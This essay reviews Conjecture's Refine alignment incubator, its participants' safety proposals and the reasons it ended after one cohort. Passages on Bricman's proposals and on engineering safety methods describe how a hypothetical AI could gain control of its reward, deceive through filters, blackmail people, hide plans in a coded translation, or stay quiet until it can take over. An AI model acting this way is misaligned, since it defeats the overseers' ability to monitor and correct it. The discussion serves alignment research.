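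The independence assumption matters a lot because people who share a mistaken view of the problem may all fail for the same reason, and adding more people like them won't help much. This is the best reason to want different agendas rather than just more of them. It is also a reason to worry about giving every participant the same reading, mentor and two central ideas.

Reviewers also have to recognize which agendas are good. If one of fifty agendas is good on average, reviewers who wrongly approve 10% of the bad ones will approve about five bad agendas alongside the good one. That might be tolerable in a field where experiments soon expose mistakes, but in alignment the bad agendas could use up money and attention for years. Shimi would answer that researchers learn from failures too, but they learn much less when nobody can tell which agendas have failed.

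*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, published in April 2023 after Refine had ended, challenged Refine's argument more directly. It argued that much alignment research consisted of long chains of reasoning from intuition instead of building on established scientific theories, so later work couldn't build on it. In the discussion that followed, the writer quoted Shimi's call for far more conceptual approaches and disagreed. Given limited resources and the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, the writer thought the best number of approaches was probably five to seven, or even fewer.

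The writer reasoned that several sound approaches used together would cover nearly all the complexity of human values, and that three or four might be enough. Researchers should therefore develop the approaches that already had support, since AI companies were more likely to use those. The writer still welcomed as much originality as possible on related problems, such as information security and how to govern society after advanced AI arrives.

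A director of MATS replied that the program tried to combine broad knowledge, technical depth and original thinking, and didn't try to maximize originality either. But the director saw some chance that existing methods, including human feedback and better supervision of AI systems, would not be enough even in combination, and that the field would need radically new ones. The director also worried that making a system safer could make it less capable, so it would lose out to unsafe competitors. The letter's writer gave this concern about a 10% chance of being valid.

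If the chance is close to 10%, it easily justifies paying a few people to look for something new. The writer's figure of five to seven approaches depends on the claim that a small group of them would cover nearly all of human values, which nobody can measure. The complaint about weak foundations is more persuasive, because a newcomer who knows some cognitive science or control theory has more to build on and can more easily tell when an idea is wrong.

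This doesn't contradict Shimi's point that knowledge may be a handicap, because he meant knowledge of alignment, not of other sciences. Someone could study another science for years, read only a little about alignment and then try to contribute something original. That fits his criterion of access to unusual ideas and is close to what PIBBSS was doing. The letter also argued that MATS should teach much more philosophy of science, which was the subject of Refine's first week. One reader agreed and recommended Chang's books, having heard about them from people at Conjecture.

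### Whether three months is long enough

Refine's selection criteria describe a temperament, which is hard to judge from an application. A month with a work task may show whether a person writes clearly and responds to criticism, but it can't show whether they will keep working on a confusing question for two years. Past work is better evidence, but people who have already produced original alignment research need an incubator less.

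There are also reasons to doubt that a short program can teach originality. In the discussion of the open letter, one commenter pointed out that people in traditional sciences often learn to do research by spending years on toy problems that no serious researcher would choose. Shimi hoped for new research directions after ten weeks. He could fairly reply that his participants weren't starting from nothing, and that having a promising idea takes less time than becoming a mature researcher.

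The organizers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar with thirty participants in 2026, had a different worry about short programs. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, they argue that the only predictable way to produce readable work quickly in an unsettled field is to accept someone's framing too early. They told participants not to attempt anything they could make significant progress on in a month. They also had participants teach one another, partly because good mentors were scarce and partly because they thought a traditional mentor discouraged independence. Linsefors, who had taken part in Refine, was one of the seminar's mentors.

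AFFINE's participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. Participants could give such high scores because they enjoyed a month of discussion and felt that they understood the problem better, without having become more original. The organizers mainly wanted participants to learn to think more freely, but admitted that they couldn't measure whether this had happened.

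If they are right about deadlines, Refine partly undermined its own aim. Participants had to publish after a week and have something fundable after three months, and the safest way to do both was to write about ideas that established researchers would recognize. But removing the deadlines would have brought back the problem Shimi started with, since a newcomer who publishes nothing gets no feedback from outside the program. The blog-post days were a reasonable compromise because a short post commits its writer to very little. Having to win a grant by November probably discouraged strange ideas more, and ending the program with another six months of stipend might have been better than helping with applications.

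## What Refine's participants wrote

Refine's five participants published quickly. They wrote 19 of the 26 posts that LessWrong lists about the program: Paul Bricman wrote eight, Chin Ze Shen seven, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linda Linsefors one. The full total is a little higher because the list omits Tamsin Leake's posts. Shimi wanted participants to arrive at agendas radically different from the existing ones, and these posts show how far they got. Many were first attempts. The posts of 20 August, for example, came after a single week of developing ideas.

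### Testing safety proposals against a story

Bricman had a background in machine learning and thought the most plausible AI disasters involved systems built with today's methods. In *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* (2022), he suggested using detailed stories about such disasters as benchmarks, which in machine learning are standard tests for comparing methods. A rater reads a scenario in which the developers take minimal precautions and estimates how likely it is to end in human extinction. The rater then estimates the likelihood again, assuming the developers also adopted a particular safety proposal, and a better proposal produces a larger drop.

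For example, a rater whose estimate falls from 60% to 45% would credit the proposal with 15 percentage points. Another rater who notices a way around it might credit it with only two. Bricman accepted that the estimates would be messy, since they depend on what each rater believes and can imagine, but thought they could still help people decide which proposals deserved more work. He compared them to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that drew attention to a promising kind of neural network around 2013. The comparison is too generous, because raters who disagree about a scenario can't settle the disagreement by rerunning a test, as people can with an ImageNet score.

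A proposal might also do well on one scenario and fail on the next. Bricman suggested that researchers could collect scenarios that each cover a broad class of problem, such as deception in general. Alternatively, they could try to map a proposal's whole "attack surface", all the places where something could defeat it, and treat each scenario as a hit on part of that surface.

He tried the method on a story by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do science on a computer, using the screen, mouse and keyboard. Alex starts by imitating people and then learns mainly from human ratings of its work on many kinds of task. It behaves well in the laboratory, so Magma connects it to the internet. Alex understands its situation well enough to see that the most reliable way to get high ratings is to control the rating process and prevent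 people from interfering, so it does both.

One proposal Bricman tested was "latent resonators", filters that strengthen some patterns in a model's internal activity and weaken others. Magma would choose problems that Alex could solve with or without deception, and have Alex solve each one several times, perhaps with different wording or added noise. It would then keep only the patterns that occurred in every attempt. If Alex deceived people in only some attempts, the filter would remove the deceptive pattern.

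In a simplified case, Alex reads and plans in every attempt, but calculates in only one and deceives in only one. The filter preserves reading and planning and removes deception, but it also removes calculation, which Alex may need. If Alex guesses what Magma is doing, it can also get its deception through the filter by deceiving in every attempt.

Bricman proposed reversing the test. Magma could set problems that strongly reward deception, look for the pattern common to all of Alex's attempts, and build a filter that weakens it. But in the simplified case the attempts would have reading, planning and deceiving in common, and weakening all three would leave Alex unable to do much. To isolate deception, Magma would have to subtract the patterns found in attempts it knew to be honest, and identifying honest attempts is a large part of the original problem. Bricman recognized that deception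 might be hard to separate from general skills, and suggested comparing Alex with a copy saved just before it learned to deceive. He noted that learning to deceive might also have changed Alex's other patterns, which would make the comparison less clear.

He went through several more ways the filters could fail:

- Alex might use a different internal pattern to deceive people about each subject. Magma might notice how much capacity this takes up, because researchers had used the same mathematics to measure spare capacity in small networks.
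- Alex might store its plans in a document instead of remembering them. It would still have to read the document and act on it, and the filter could respond then.
- Alex might use blackmail, which doesn't require deception.
- Alex might attack the filters. Bricman suggested finding the patterns behind hacking by entering Alex in a computer-security contest, and then weakening those as well.

His other proposal, "deontic arrays", would give Alex a second source of reward. Magma would collect a large charter of moral principles, word each one in several ways, and generate a negated version of each. A model would judge whether Alex's actions fit the principles better than their negations, and Alex would get more reward when they did. To find gaps, Magma would remove part of the charter in an isolated test environment and check whether the remaining principles still kept Alex from violating the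 missing ones.

The reward from the charter would have to compete with the reward from human ratings. Suppose one action earns 100 from the raters but only 1 from the charter, while another earns 20 from each. If Magma averages the two rewards, the first action scores higher, 50.5 to 20. If it uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, the second action scores higher, 20 to 10. But with no upper limit on the ratings, an action that earned 1,000 from the raters and 1 from the charter would score about 32, more than the second action's 20. Bricman therefore thought it safer to limit both rewards.

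That deals with the arithmetic, but Alex could still look for actions that the judging model wrongly rates as moral. If Alex itself is the judge, it might learn to rate whatever it does as moral. Bricman also worried that a charter that successfully controlled a powerful system could lock in its writers' moral views, which later generations might find badly mistaken.

Bricman never gave a number for either proposal, so the exercise didn't test whether the benchmark could rank proposals, which was its purpose. It did make him work out how each one would operate and who might defeat it, and he found this valuable. In the post's only two comments, a reader suggested a thorough review of earlier work on teaching ethics to AI systems, and Bricman replied that he had considered one. Neither comment discussed the scoring method.

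Bricman's agenda wasn't radically different, because he took his scenario and his view of the risk from existing research and both proposals were additions to ordinary training. The scoring method was more unusual, but it is a way to judge other people's agendas, and testing it would require many raters.

### Tying an AI system's concepts to human ones

By 16 September Bricman had posted two more proposals, both procedures for working out what people want. One set a system against an evaluator that would improve along with it, and the other drew inferences from a collection of principles. He saw the need for developers to choose the right procedure in advance as a shortcoming of both. His next proposal, "representational tethers", was one of the four listed in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*. It would push a model to work with concepts that people also use, in the hope that it would form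 an accurate concept of what people value.

The proposal assumes the network has a bottleneck, a narrow layer that all its information has to pass through. One translator turns the activity at the bottleneck into something human, such as a pattern of brain activity or a passage of text, and a second turns the result back into network activity. Both translators are networks that are trained alongside the main model.

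Bricman borrowed two standards from machine translation. A translation is adequate if it preserves the meaning and fluent if it sounds natural to a native speaker. He described the method in words, but it amounts to adding two penalties to the ordinary training objective:

Loss = task loss + *a* × |*z* − *B*(*F*(*z*))|² + *b* × *D*(*F*(*z*))

Here *z* is the activity at the bottleneck, *F* translates it into human terms, and *B* translates it back. The first penalty measures how much the round trip changes *z*. The second uses *D*, which measures how far the translation is from real examples of human text or brain activity. The numbers *a* and *b* weight the two penalties.

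The method needs both penalties. With only the first, the translators could pick two words, treat them as 0 and 1, and write out the network's activity in binary. The round trip would be perfect, but nobody could read the text. The first translator could also produce elegant sentences unrelated to the network's activity if only the second penalty applied. Both penalties are low only if the network's concepts fit reasonably well into human terms, so training should push the network towards such concepts.

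Developers could go further and replace the original activity with the version produced by the round-trip translation. The rest of the network would then receive only the information that the translation kept, so preserving the meaning would help the model do its main task.

People would also have to understand the result, and no one could read a translation into brain activity from a screen. Bricman considered stimulating a supervisor's brain with the translated patterns, but thought existing technology was far too crude. He also considered designing the bottleneck to work like a new language, with a limited set of symbols that people (perhaps children especially) could learn. He thought the most realistic choice was to translate into written text from the start, so that supervisors could read the model's thoughts and possibly edit them, but people's writing captures their thoughts less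 completely than a sufficiently good record of their brain activity would.

The tether breaks most seriously if the text is fluent and survives the round trip but is still wrong. Suppose one translator writes "blue" whenever the network represents red, and the other reverses the swap. The round trip loses nothing, and most of the sentences still sound normal, though a fluency measure might detect odd ones, such as a description of blue flowers as romantic. A more elaborate code could hide much more than a color.

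Machine-translation researchers prevent this by including some sentence pairs they know match. Developers could similarly collect cases where a person and the model encounter the same thing, and train the translators on the matched representations. Bricman wasn't sure how serious the problem was, because a code that sounded natural in every context might be nearly as hard to find as an honest translation. That may be true of a code covering every subject, but a model would only need to mistranslate occasionally to conceal one plan, and a few altered sentences would barely affect either penalty.

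He discussed other weaknesses too. A capable model might learn to exploit the fluency measure, particularly for brain activity, where the public datasets he knew of covered only about 30,000 people for short periods. One second of the model's thinking might take an hour to read. Developers could limit the length and technicality of the text, but that would also limit the model to thoughts people can follow, and a competitor might drop the limit to get better results. The model might also use the text to manipulate its readers. Bricman argued that its intention to do so would have to pass through the bottleneck too, where automated checks might catch it, though this only helps if the translation is accurate.

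Research outside the program supports the idea behind the first step. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports that AI agents whose representations resemble people's can more safely explore and learn an individual's values. This finding doesn't address the hard part of Bricman's proposal, which is keeping the translation faithful when the model might benefit from distorting it.

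The post has no comments on LessWrong, although Shimi and three other participants gave feedback before Bricman published it. He acknowledged that the idea resembled about half a dozen others, including Eric Drexler's proposal for models whose internal representations work more like language. Using the errors from translating back and forth to shape a model's concepts is a definite contribution, and Bricman pointed out that researchers could test parts of the idea on existing models. By Refine's standard, it is still a variation on interpretability research. It could have become a good research bet if Bricman had spent the next six months on experiments, but by the end of September he had moved on to how several optimizing systems affect each other, and by mid-October to cataloguing priors.

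### Methods from the oil and gas industry

Chin Ze Shen, who posts as zeshen, knew a little about safety work in oil and gas production. In *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* (2022), he explained how engineers keep industrial plants safe and looked for parallels in AI. He questioned how useful the parallels would be, but hoped the post would at least be what Shimi called a "productive mistake".

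Chin based the approach on Heinrich's law, an old rule of thumb from workplace safety that for every accident causing a major injury, about 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. The exact numbers don't matter much. The idea is that serious accidents and near misses share causes, so a plant that investigates every loose cable and small leak will also have fewer deaths.

He described six methods and suggested a use in AI for most of them. The last column of the table adds a problem that each method faces when the system being controlled can work against its safeguards.

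| Method | In a plant | For AI | If the system resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | A team lists what could go wrong, why, and what would limit the damage | Ask what a model can do, what it can access and how it might fail | The system may find a failure that isn't on the list |
| Risk matrix | Engineers rank hazards by likelihood and severity | Give attention to severe risks even if they seem unlikely | Past frequency says little about what the system will choose to do |
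| Bow-tie diagram | A central accident, with its causes on the left and consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides | Ask whether there is an off switch and how likely it is to work | The system may disable the switch beforehand |
| Swiss cheese model | Several imperfect barriers, so that one catches what another misses | Combine interpretability tools, limits on optimization and training against harmful output | The system can search for a route through all of them |
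| Change management | A mixed team reviews every modification for new hazards | Review a model again when developers make it larger or add data | The system may behave differently when it recognizes a review |
| Hierarchy of controls | Remove the hazard if possible, and rely on protective equipment last | If developers can't remove dishonesty, try to extract what the model knows | The weaker controls depend on the system's cooperation |

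Chin recognized much of this limit. He wrote that engineers developed these tools for concrete, bounded problems, and that the tools might be relevant only to fairly predictable AI tools and might even distract people from the hard part of alignment. He also assumed that AI would improve slowly and cause a series of increasingly severe accidents, which would give developers time to learn. Of Shimi's six assumptions, he was relying on boundedness and iteration. He stated these assumptions openly, as Shimi wanted researchers to do.

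He didn't discuss in detail how a system might act against its safeguards, which is where the comparison with a plant is weakest. Minor leaks at a plant are useful warnings because they have the same causes as major ones. But a system that wanted to take control, and knew that developers would correct it if they noticed, would have a reason to avoid minor incidents until it could succeed. A clean record would then be reassuring about accidents but very weak evidence about what the system might do deliberately.

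The Swiss cheese model has a similar problem, because its barriers can share a weakness. Suppose there are three barriers and each misses one failure in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same failure one time in 1,000. But if whatever gets a system past the first barrier also gives it an even chance of passing each of the others, all three fail 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the time, or one time in 40, which is 25 times as often. Engineers know this problem from cases such as a flood that disables both a pump and its backup. A capable adversary makes it worse, because it can look for the shared weakness and wait for the right moment to use it.

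The methods still have uses. Current systems fail by accident in many ways, and reviewing every change to a model is sensible whether or not the model would resist. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and criticized them using engineering and established theories of risk. They argued that the benchmarks would improve if they followed established risk-management principles and clearly stated what they can't measure. This use is narrower than the one Chin had in mind, and more promising, because a benchmark has a definite purpose that engineers can check it against.

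*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to Joshua Achiam, who was at OpenAI when it appeared. Achiam had written in 2021 that adopting safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough, and that people worried about extinction were making a serious mistake by rejecting them wholesale. Chin, more cautiously, thought the methods would mostly raise common-sense questions, and that a reliable procedure for asking them might protect against human negligence.

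Readers liked the post. Two of its four comments were substantial, but none of the four raised the objection about systems that resist. One reader planned to use the risk matrix to explain that a sudden jump in AI abilities could be unlikely but still intolerable. That reader also argued for standard safety tests in a secure environment before any group deployed a new model. Another linked to a critic of risk matrices and thought perfect safety would prevent all innovation, so the next best thing was to react well when problems appeared.

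The post is close to the kind of transfer between fields that PIBBSS wanted, but in alignment it was a variation on a known approach. Chin mentioned that Dan Hendrycks had already used the Swiss cheese picture to illustrate *Pragmatic AI Safety*. On 31 October, Chin published a much longer post on the subject, about building safety into machine-learning development. His other posts included a summary and critique of a machine-learning safety course and *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*. These explain existing research, but they probably helped beginners more than another speculative proposal would have.

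### Ideas that could have become agendas

Gietelink Oldenziel had more ideas than he could write up, so Shimi suggested that he publish a list. *All the posts I will never write* (2022) describes dozens of possible posts, mostly in a few sentences each. They cover prediction markets, the foundations of mathematics, the physics of life, mental fatigue and why the Fields Medal became so prestigious. For the blog-post day in September, he wrote shortforms, LessWrong's format for brief notes. He summarized a later batch in *Refine: what helped me write more?*, posted in October.

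Gietelink Oldenziel further developed an idea from the August list, that multistep fidelity explains rapid capability gain. Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether AI abilities will improve steadily or in sudden jumps. He pointed out that a steady improvement in one quantity can produce a jump in another. If a process has *n* steps that must all go right, and each independently goes wrong with probability *e*, the whole process succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

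| Chance of error at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Reducing the error rate per step from 5% to 0.1% makes a ten-step task somewhat more reliable, but it raises a 100-step task's chance of success from almost zero to 90%. The jump comes when the error rate falls to around one divided by the number of steps, so longer tasks show a similar jump at lower error rates. Gietelink Oldenziel thought this pattern might explain jumps in cultural transmission, economic development, planning and the origin of life. For example, a group can pass on a complicated craft only if each generation copies nearly all of it correctly.

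The formula assumes that nobody notices or corrects a mistake, but a carpenter who cuts a board too short can usually cut another one. With error correction, long tasks become possible at much higher error rates, and improvement may depend more on how often the worker notices a mistake. The idea is somewhat reassuring because, if it explains why an ability appears suddenly, people could predict the jump by measuring the reliability of single steps. Someone could have tested the idea against real tasks, and it would have made a reasonable start to a research project.

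The list's other idea directly relevant to alignment was that some problems have a "conservation of difficulty". Gietelink Oldenziel compared them to squishy gel toys, which bulge at one end when you squeeze the other. Someone who attacks such a problem directly seems to be making progress but has only moved the difficulty. He thought this happened often when a solution has to work in the worst case or against an adversary, and suggested that alignment might be such a problem.

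Bricman's tethers, for example, were meant to avoid the difficulty of specifying human values exactly by requiring the model's thoughts to translate into natural language. But this required a measure of fluency that a clever model couldn't exploit, and Bricman observed that he now needed an exact specification of natural language instead of one for human values. His latent resonators had the same problem, because using them to remove deception required knowing which of Alex's attempts were honest.

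But moving a difficulty can be progress if it ends up somewhere easier. With encryption, people still have to keep a key secret, but a short key is much easier to protect than a long message. Conservation of difficulty is only a warning unless someone can say when it applies, perhaps by proving that any solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. Gietelink Oldenziel gave no such test. The warning is still useful because a researcher who has replaced one hard question with another can ask whether the second is any easier.

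The August list drew eight comments, more than most Refine posts. The most thoughtful was about a planned post on Aumann's agreement theorem. According to the theorem, two rational people who start from the same assumptions can't continue to disagree once each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to collect the reasons it fails in practice. The commenter thought people paid too much attention to the failures, because in most conversations people believe what they're told. For example, when the commenter's girlfriend asks what they can have for dinner, she believes the answer, because the commenter ordered the ingredients and has no reason to lie.

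Another reader questioned his claim that death is how living things deal with inevitable decay, since the cells that produce eggs and sperm have to stay intact from one generation to the next. Someone answered that these cells do decay, but that reproduction and selection remove the damage faster than it builds up. A third reader, describing a post they had not written, argued that an AI system that lets people change its goals would also let malicious people change them. Exchanges like these are roughly what Shimi wanted from the blog-post days. Each took the writer a paragraph and showed which ideas other people could argue with.

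The list contained more unfamiliar ideas than anything else the participants published, but it didn't amount to an agenda. The parts closest to alignment were less original. Five of the planned posts would have explained or examined the work of Vanessa Kosoy, one of Refine's outside reviewers. In October Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he worked better with short formats, lower expectations and collaborators, especially Adam Shai. He also found it much easier to write in the London office than at home, where nobody else was interested in alignment.

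### Formal guarantees and research support

Leake thought much of the field was working on the wrong thing. In an essay written as part of the program, Leake argued that the resources needed to destroy the world keep shrinking, and that the likeliest disaster was an AI system that improves itself until nobody can oppose it. Leake expected this within the decade or the next, and compared three ways to respond:

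- **Build a fully aligned system first.** It would become powerful enough to prevent other disasters, and its goals would be good enough that people could trust it with that power.
- **Get everyone to build only weak, safe systems.** Leake called this "sponge coordination", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a sponge is perfectly safe but doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous.
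- **Take some other drastic action that improves the odds.** Leake thought it was very hard to know in advance which actions would help.

Leake doubted that coordination could last, because more groups would have to agree as costs fell. The last two options would at best give researchers more time to work on the first. Leake therefore wanted researchers to start from what a full solution requires, even if they couldn't yet see how to build it. Methods that are easy to apply but don't solve the whole problem might give developers false confidence or make AI more capable. In the worst case, a system that had learned only part of what people value might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

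On this view, researchers should first write down a goal and then build a system that provably pursues it. If a system always chooses the action *a* that maximizes a known function *U*(*a*), people at least know what it is trying to achieve and can focus on finding a *U* that would lead to a good world. Herrmann's PIBBSS team had found that an observer can describe almost anything as a maximizer by choosing the function afterwards. Leake's plan avoids this problem by choosing the function first. It still requires a precise statement of what people value, which Bricman thought nobody would have in time. Nobody knew how to build a powerful system that demonstrably maximizes a chosen function, either, since ordinary training gives developers no such guarantee.

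The reader who left the only long comment on the essay called it among the clearest accounts of the whole problem. The reader liked the term "sponge coordination" and agreed that the approach wouldn't work, but didn't think an AI system had to improve itself to be catastrophic, and observed that practical systems seemed to be getting further from understanding how they worked. This matters because Leake dismisses many other approaches on the grounds that a self-improving competitor would overtake them. The reader also warned against assuming that a good goal has to be a function of the physical state of the world, since many moral theories don't take that form.

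Leake and Bricman reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether to start from current machine learning, which is some evidence that sharing a mentor and a reading list hadn't pushed Refine's participants into one view of the problem. But each ended up near a position that other people already held. Leake's essay makes a clear case for a known agenda that owes a great deal to Yudkowsky and Kosoy. It quotes at length Kosoy's comparison with cryptographers, who can prove a protocol secure against every possible attack as long as certain assumptions hold.

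Leake probably also wrote *ordering capability thresholds*, the fourth post listed for September's blog-post day, because the other three were by Bricman, Chin and Gietelink Oldenziel, and the title is in lower case, like everything in Leake's essay. If Leake did write it, Linsefors was the participant who published nothing that week because of a trial in a research support role.

LessWrong's list has one post by Linsefors, *How I think about alignment*, from 13 August. It received 11 comments, more than any other participant's post on the list. Bricman later thanked Linsefors for discussions behind his benchmark post, and Leake for feedback on drafts. Linsefors may have improved several of the other participants' ideas. Good criticism is valuable in a field where newcomers get so little feedback, though Refine had set out to produce people with their own agendas.

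## Why Refine ended after one cohort

Shimi announced on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the first cohort finished, that he wasn't planning another. None followed, and LessWrong's page on Refine, last updated in November 2025, describes the incubator in the past tense. In April he had told applicants to expect further cohorts. In Conjecture's July post on the model behind Refine, he had called the program an experiment. He said repeating and expanding it would become one of the company's priorities if it worked, and that otherwise the company would learn what it could and try other ways of producing varied conceptual research.

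### The result

Conjecture's retrospective gives an outcome for each of the five participants, without saying who was who:

- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but neither bet was radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means bringing people into a field and supporting them there.
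- One felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment.

Refine aimed to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Shimi scored the result as 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure.

Shimi was happy with much of the rest. The participants had become more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas. They had met many alignment researchers, several of whom told him that participants had finished the program with a deep understanding of the problem. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Shimi had also learned a lot about management. He expected most of the participants, and perhaps all, to make relevant contributions to the field.

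The survey is weak evidence because it covers five people who had just spent three months together and were answering their mentor. The praise from other researchers is somewhat better evidence. Shimi admitted in a footnote that there was negative feedback too, but argued that alignment researchers are so negative by default that their positive comments mean a lot. That is fair, but he also acknowledged that some participants were already working in alignment when they arrived, so they must have gained part of their understanding before August.

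The score of 0 out of 5 is Shimi's own judgment of work he had supervised. The retrospective reports only general feedback from the five outside reviewers. A verdict from each of them would have been more useful, because they had less reason than Shimi to be generous or hard on the program.

### What went wrong in running it

Shimi thought he hadn't pursued the program's goal hard enough, starting with where he advertised. To find a linguist or a sociologist, he would have had to deliberately reach out beyond effective altruist and rationalist websites, and he noted that even PIBBSS had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

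He also thought he should have selected more strictly. If people are to do independent research on alignment straight after a program, he now believed, they need to:

- want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible
- be able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of working independently
- generate their own ideas
- make mistakes and change their minds

Most of the five did well by these standards, but every one of them had at least one trait that needed work.

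Selecting for all four traits requires a lot of applicants. If half of all applicants have each trait, and the traits are independent, only one applicant in 16 has all four. A program would then need about 80 applicants to fill five places, even if it could identify the right people perfectly. The traits are probably positively correlated to some extent, which would lower that number.

A bigger problem is that wider advertising tends to reach people whom stricter selection would reject. A sociologist who first hears of alignment from a poster is unlikely to want to start conceptual research on it immediately, let alone give up a secure job for it. People who have been reading about alignment for years are the most likely to have all four traits, and they are mostly on the websites where Shimi had already advertised. PIBBSS could recruit from further outside the field because it gave fellows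 a topic and a mentor, and didn't expect them to become independent alignment researchers by September.

The third fault was in the teaching. Participants had spent most of their time discussing Shimi's two central ideas and getting feedback on their own ideas. He now thought they should first have built what he called a "gears-level" model of alignment, one detailed enough to show how the parts of the problem affect each other. He would have helped them build it through explicit exercises, a quick tour of the whole field, and an early stage in which they tried to find as many holes as possible in existing accounts of the problem.

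Shimi thought participants had developed such a model by the end, but too late for it to help much. When someone without such a model shares an idea, a mentor has to work out how the idea relates to alignment before giving useful feedback. Shimi called this "translation effort" and thought his feedback would have been vastly more effective without it.

This is probably right, but it reverses part of the original design. Before the program began, Shimi had reduced the time for existing views and regarded familiarity with the field as a possible handicap. Teaching participants the state of the art makes their ideas more relevant but might make them less unusual. Having participants criticize each view as they learn it may be the best compromise, because people who have just found three flaws in an agenda are less likely to adopt it without thinking.

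### Whether Refine had the right target

Shimi then questioned the target itself. He argued that someone who trains people to find new agendas avoids the hardest part of alignment, working out what concretely needs to be done and who could do it, by leaving those questions to the next generation.

He didn't think this was always a mistake. If advanced AI is decades away, new researchers have time to train others, and the benefits compound. Even if little time remains, training others may be the best option for someone who has no ideas of their own. But Shimi believed he had a plan. His epistemology team at Conjecture was studying why alignment is hard and how researchers might deal with the difficulties, and he thought almost nobody else was doing this. He also thought he was worse at field-building than nearly every field-builder he knew. His main contribution to a program was his own ideas,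 which he could share without running one.

This is a convincing reason for him to return to research, if he was a poor field-builder with a promising research plan. It is a weaker argument about Refine's target, because it would apply to anyone who believed in their own plan, as most alignment researchers who have one do.

It is also hard to reconcile with his July argument that alignment needed many angles of attack. An epistemology team with a single plan adds only one. If he was right in July, his confidence in that one should have mattered little compared with the chance of finding several others. In July he had also thought that epistemology researchers would make good mentors for programs like Refine, but by November the epistemology team and Refine were competing for his time.

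The epistemology work didn't stay central to Conjecture for long. According to an anonymous critique of the company published in June 2023, epistemology, interpretability and conceptual alignment were the three parts of a research agenda that lasted from March to November 2022. Conjecture then turned to "cognitive emulation", which aims to build AI systems with bounded abilities that think in roughly human ways. Neither Shimi nor the critique attributes Refine's closure to this change or to a shortage of money. Conjecture (2022), a company retrospective dated the day before Shimi's, lists running Refine among the company's activities in its first months, along with raising investment and exploring research agendas. Shimi later did more public writing, and in 2024 he, Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and others published *The Compendium*, a long explanation for general readers of how AI could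 cause human extinction.

### Whether MATS could take over

Shimi's last reason for ending Refine was that SERI MATS was already doing a great job of increasing the amount of conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. A reader of Conjecture's post doubted that the two programs were similar enough to justify stopping. MATS didn't generally push people to develop radically different agendas, and it had recruited almost entirely from the same communities where Refine had found its participants. Another reader, who had taken part in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended than the later rounds, which had moved towards apprenticeship.

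In reply, Shimi said he had given the MATS organizers material on how untidy most scientific progress has been and why productive mistakes matter, with a short reading list from the history of science. He expected them to use it in a future round. He also had the impression that MATS was trying to show participants more of the field than their own mentor's view. The main thing he didn't expect MATS to do was reach people with very different backgrounds, but he thought PIBBSS had a reasonable chance of doing so.

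In his reply, he also explained why Refine had come to seem less necessary. When he had the idea, most of these programs didn't exist or weren't well established. People outside America had no program they could attend in person, and no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. By late 2022, he thought, MATS, PIBBSS and others such as ARENA were fixing both problems.

One reader asked whether anyone had statistics on how many conceptual researchers MATS or similar programs had produced, and Shimi didn't know of any. He was therefore comparing a strict count of his own program's results with a general impression of another's. The number of MATS participants who had arrived at radically different agendas might well have been close to zero too, though MATS wasn't trying to produce such agendas.

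Later evidence suggests that MATS didn't replace Refine. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, Kidd reported on 31 interviews that MATS held in early 2024 with senior researchers, funders and others in AI safety. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a few existing research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. There were also few openings for people who wanted to do theoretical work outside prosaic alignment.

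In the discussion that followed, one of the people behind the report said MATS wanted to keep supporting novel ideas where it could, "but we aren't Refine". A critic replied that this described what MATS did but gave no reason for it. The critic asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, funding and well-defined projects would be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising direction. A program that trained people for the available jobs would reinforce the imbalance, whether or not it was justified.

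The defense was that MATS had to place its participants, and that many newcomers would have to leave the field if it encouraged them to develop unusual theories nobody would fund. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that the gap Shimi had described in 2022 was still there two years later, partly for lack of funding.

### What a score of zero can show

If each participant in a program like Refine has a 10% chance of developing a radically different agenda, the probability that none of five does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the chance is 20%, that probability is still 33%. It falls to 5% only when the chance reaches about 45%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Refine could turn most carefully chosen people into original researchers, but hardly any evidence against the idea that it could do this for one in ten. Shimi had argued for trying many approaches because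 he expected most to fall short, so one in ten would have been a good success rate.

The three-month limit makes the lack of distinct new agendas even less surprising. Shimi had named John Wentworth as an example of the researchers he hoped to produce, but someone judging Wentworth's work three months after he quit his job might not have seen a distinct agenda either. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than Shimi did. The commenter thought three months was clearly too short, and would have expected very few new directions even from a program that did everything right, with variations on current approaches as the most common kind of success.

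It was still fair of Shimi to use the standard he had announced. Organizers can nearly always find some measure by which their program succeeded, and he refused to do that. But the standard did not separate an agenda's novelty from its value, and a bad agenda can be as "radically different" from existing ones as a good one. A participant who invented something strange and useless would have raised the score to 1 out of 5, while one who greatly improved interpretability would have left it at zero.

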